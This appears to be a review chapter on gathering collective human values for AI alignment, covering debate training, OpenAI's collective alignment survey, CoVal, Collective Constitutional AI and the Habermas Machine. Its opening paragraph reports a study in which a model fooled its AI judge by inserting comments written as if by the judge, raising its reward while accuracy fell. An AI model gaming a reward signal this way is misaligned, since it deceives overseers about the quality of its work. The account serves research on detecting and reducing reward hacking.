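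Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show why an answer key matters when researchers train AI systems with debate. They trained a language model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments written as if by the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. When the researchers added a critic that earned points by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's statements because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

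Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgements may be different, because an AI judge with no objective truth to refer to may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive or flattering arguments. They could tell that their model was misleading the judge because they checked its answers against correct ones withheld from the debate training. If they had trained it on questions like assisted dying, they would have seen the reward rise without knowing whether the arguments were improving or the model was learning what the judge favoured.

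## Studies that collect reasons and group deliberation

A debate verdict shows which adviser won, but not why the judge preferred that side. Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, or let them respond to one another's views before giving a final answer. Even on contested value questions, these methods can show whether two people who chose the same reply wanted the same thing from it, and whether people who disagree can accept a common statement.

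### Comparing people's rankings with a company's rules

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged replies to prompts for which people might reasonably want different answers. Each prompt had four replies, three written by a model to represent different opinions about the best answer and one supplied by GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, explained their ranking and rated a list of criteria. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

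The researchers gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and had it rank the same replies according to the document's rules. The people surveyed were not asked to read it. On average, their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

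An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed with the ranking made using the rules on the same fifth of the prompts, in which case the rules were plainly out of line with what people wanted. It could also mean that a fifth of people disagreed on each prompt, in which case changing the rules would displease more people than it pleased. The figure also depends on the ranker. GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why its rankings agreed with people's. Having it rank the replies without the rules would show how much the rules contributed.

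The researchers turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In an automated process, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and kept the wording that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a reply to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated process missed. The researchers did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

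OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the changes OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not manipulate people by exploiting an individual's or group's characteristics. The new rule kept that condition but made clear that content for a broad audience was acceptable whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that participants supported. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, but the company considered large-scale targeting of individuals too risky. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards.

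OpenAI points out that participants judged each reply in isolation and did not have to consider what would happen if a model sent millions of tailored political messages. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote on policy. But it also means nobody knows what participants would have chosen if they had considered that risk, and OpenAI made that judgement for them.

### The criteria behind the rankings

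In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released a dataset of the criteria from the same survey. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria and rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, which only they rated. The researchers used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

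The full version of the dataset keeps all of these, including those that conflict. To score a reply, the researchers add up the following quantity for every criterion the reply meets:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest possible score. The fourth root gives only a little extra weight to criteria that many people rated. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10.

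The condensed version has at most four criteria per prompt. To produce it, language models, with human review, merged similar criteria and selected the most highly rated ones that were compatible with each other. A reply's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

| Criterion in the full version | What happened to it in the condensed version |
|---|---|
| Give arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion | Kept |
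| Stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way | The exception disappeared |
| Use data from real trials of basic income | Kept |
| Avoid outcomes unrelated to the US economy | Removed |
| Explain how and why the idea arose | Removed |
| Consider a basic income that prevents starvation but doesn't cover all living costs | Became an example in a criterion about work incentives |

Participants disagreed about whether the reply should ever reach a conclusion. Some wanted it to stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming, while others wanted users to decide for themselves and might reject a verdict even then. The condensed version leaves the decision to users, so a model trained on it would not learn that some participants wanted an exception for overwhelming evidence.

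Condensing can also settle a moral dispute. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. Under one condensed criterion, the model should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but under another it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people share that moral position, but a parent who rejects it would not consider the reply neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

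Written criteria let readers see such choices and object to them, whereas an ordinary reward model would show only that one reply scored higher. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than the chat version of GPT-5 on this prompt because it encouraged unconditional love for the child and supplied a short script. Anyone who thinks an assistant should not give parents that advice can remove the criterion and recalculate the scores.

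### Predicting a person and predicting a group

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new replies, using 140 of the prompts and 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. Participants ranked three replies to each prompt. One was the favourite from the original survey. A language model had rewritten another to meet up to three more of the criteria, and had rewritten the third the same number of times to improve only general helpfulness and clarity.

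When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking more often, on 75% of the pairs for the full version and 76% for the condensed one.

Both results are possible because a combined ranking averages out individual differences. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the same reply in every pair, and the scores favour the more popular reply in three pairs out of four. The scores then match the group's order 75% of the time, but they match individual choices only

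0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

of the time. Even scores that always favoured the more popular reply would match only 70% of individual choices, because 30% of people disagree with the group.

Whether 60% is a good result depends on how often participants agreed with one another. In the example, two people chosen at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the criteria would predict a person's choice slightly better than another participant's choice would. Hitzig and colleagues plot the actual rate of agreement but don't state the figure. If participants agreed as often as Ouyang and colleagues' raters did (73%), scores that always followed the majority could have been right about 84% of the time, and 60% would be much less impressive.

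The criteria did worse on the original four replies. Scores from the full version matched the group's order on 61% of pairs, and scores from the condensed version matched it on 58%. This is surprising, because participants had just read those replies when they rated and wrote the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two tests are hard to compare. The difference may be because the original replies represented different opinions, while the new ones were all versions of the same favourite. If so, the criteria may be more useful for identifying improvements to a popular answer than for predicting which side of a disagreement people will take.

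### Reasons given after a choice

Stated reasons can show that people interpreted a question differently. One prompt in CoVal asked about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". Some participants wanted the reply to list only the advantages, as the user had asked, while others wanted it to discuss power within the family and the drawbacks for women. Rankings alone would not have shown whether participants who ranked a purely economic reply high or low were judging its facts or its scope.

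But people may invent reasons after they choose, as some of Wu's participants did when they justified replies they had rejected. This could also have happened in CoVal, because participants always ranked the replies before they rated or wrote any criteria. The six ready-made criteria may also have suggested reasons that had not occurred to them. No comparison group stated its criteria before seeing the replies.

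The follow-up test is somewhat reassuring because the criteria also predicted the choices of new participants, who had not written or seen them. The criteria must therefore describe something that people other than their writers care about. But a criterion can describe what people generally like without being the reason a particular person chose a reply. The researchers pooled everyone's criteria, so the published results don't show whether a person's own reasons predicted that person's later choices. This could be tested with data from the 685 returning participants, who judged new replies to prompts they had seen before. A stricter test would be to change only the feature a person had mentioned and see whether their choice changed.

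Reasons that people invent after making a choice may still be useful. Someone might pick a reply because it is longer, then say that an assistant should present both sides. That explains the choice poorly, but it may be a principle they sincerely hold. The principle may matter more for writing rules, though the choice is not evidence for it.

### Training a model on public statements

Researchers can also train a model directly on what people say they want. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They received 1,127 statements and kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, but they did not discuss the statements.

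The researchers used the votes to sort people into two groups with different opinions, then multiplied together the shares of the two groups that agreed with a statement. If 90% of each group agrees, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in one group agrees but only 60% of the other does, it is 0.6. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other.

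This rule prevents a majority from imposing its views on the smaller group, but it also removes the most divisive statements. The resulting principles favour qualities such as objectivity and respect, which few people oppose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Similarly, PRISM participants who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it.

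Huang and colleagues then trained two models with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. They trained one on the public's principles and the other on those of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The training was otherwise the same. The two models scored almost equally on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's principles relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, which included age, disability and religion.

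It also did worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the result may be what the participants wanted. People who ask for an impartial assistant are not asking for one that shares their politics, so a model can follow their wishes while reflecting their opinions less. But the study did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

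### The Habermas Machine

In these projects, people gave reasons or voted on proposals but did not try to reach an agreement. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helps small groups write a statement that all their members can support. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. A discussion took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

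1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's written opinion.
4. A simulated election combined the predicted rankings and chose a winner. The system repeated this process to produce several statements.
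5. The group members ranked those statements themselves, and a real election chose one.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winning statement. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, which the group ranked again.
7. Finally, each person chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula but also takes each person's opinion as input, so it can predict a different ranking for each person. The elections use the Schulze method, which is based on head-to-head majorities and prevents very similar statements from splitting the vote. Its results can differ from those of the Borda count. In the earlier example about assisted dying, the Schulze method would choose the reply that gives an opinion, because a majority prefers that reply to each of the others.

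Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people agreed with them more even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

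In separate experiments without human mediators, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more effort into it. The researchers therefore showed another 245 people revised statements that either used or ignored their critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques improved the result.

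### How far people's views moved

Participants also rated their position on each question before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of the group on each side. Agreement is 20 percentage points in a group of five that splits three to two, and 60 in one that splits four to one. It rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

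People reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%. Yet in 67% of discussions they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So some people preferred the group's wording even though they had not changed their minds.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks to discuss nine questions. The participants did not hear from experts, as they usually would in a real citizens' assembly. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions opinion across the whole assembly moved in a consistent direction.

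| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other three. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in people's ratings was not significant.

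### Endorsing a statement without settling the dispute

People can endorse the same statement and still disagree about what to do. For example, five people might all accept that a law on assisted dying should respect patients' wishes and protect them from pressure, but split three to two over whether to pass a particular bill. A system trained to maximise approval is rewarded for wording that everyone accepts, even when it leaves such a disagreement unresolved.

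Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view. People may endorse it because it fairly records where they disagree, and the statement can serve as a starting point for later decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it means high approval is not evidence that a dispute is over. The change in people's positions is better evidence, and it was much smaller than the approval might lead one to expect.

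In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who write to a machine alone are not deliberating. He thinks deliberation requires people to confront one another's values and emotions, which can build trust and empathy. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect those they disagreed with, so the machine might produce only an "illusion of consensus". He also worries that people who consider an AI neutral will examine its statements less critically.

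Tessler and colleagues accept that written exchanges lack body language and the chance to form relationships, but they argue that in face-to-face discussion confident speakers can dominate and others may hide unpopular views. They also acknowledge that the system does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and they recommend using it as part of a larger process. Which format is better depends partly on the purpose. Neighbours may need to trust each other more than they need an agreed text, while a committee drafting a policy may need the text.

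### Learning or conformity

A group may converge because its members learn from one another's reasons or because they want to fit in. Of the projects in this section, only the main Habermas Machine experiments had a comparison group that helps separate these explanations. In that group, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Their agreement did not change, and the difference from the mediated groups was significant.

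This is a problem for simple versions of both explanations. People in the unmediated groups could read everyone's reasons and see how many people were on each side, but they neither learned nor conformed enough to converge. A combined statement may make other people's reasons easier to accept, and it may carry more authority because it is presented as the group's view. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities, and only the mediated groups had spent time writing critiques. The critiques were probably not essential, because views converged in a similar way in the experiment with human mediators, which had no critiques, when the human's statement won.

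Some of the other results are consistent with conformity. When a group began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. But a majority may also persuade people because it has more or better arguments. Participants wrote and answered privately, which reduces the pressure to agree, although people can still defer to a group they never meet.

In the assembly, support for easier asylum and for national pride started below half and then rose. If people had followed the majority in their own group, support would probably have fallen, unless many of the others were undecided. The rise therefore suggests that people responded to arguments or to the AI's wording. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between which way the AI's statements leaned and which way groups moved (p = 0.15), but this does not rule out a modest influence. The assembly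 also had no comparison group without AI mediation.

Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter to *Science* summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the same statement came from a person, as Cheng and colleagues did with advice about personal disputes. They could also ask participants for their views again weeks later and have them explain the other side's reasons. People who had learned something should be able to give those reasons, whether or not they had changed their minds.
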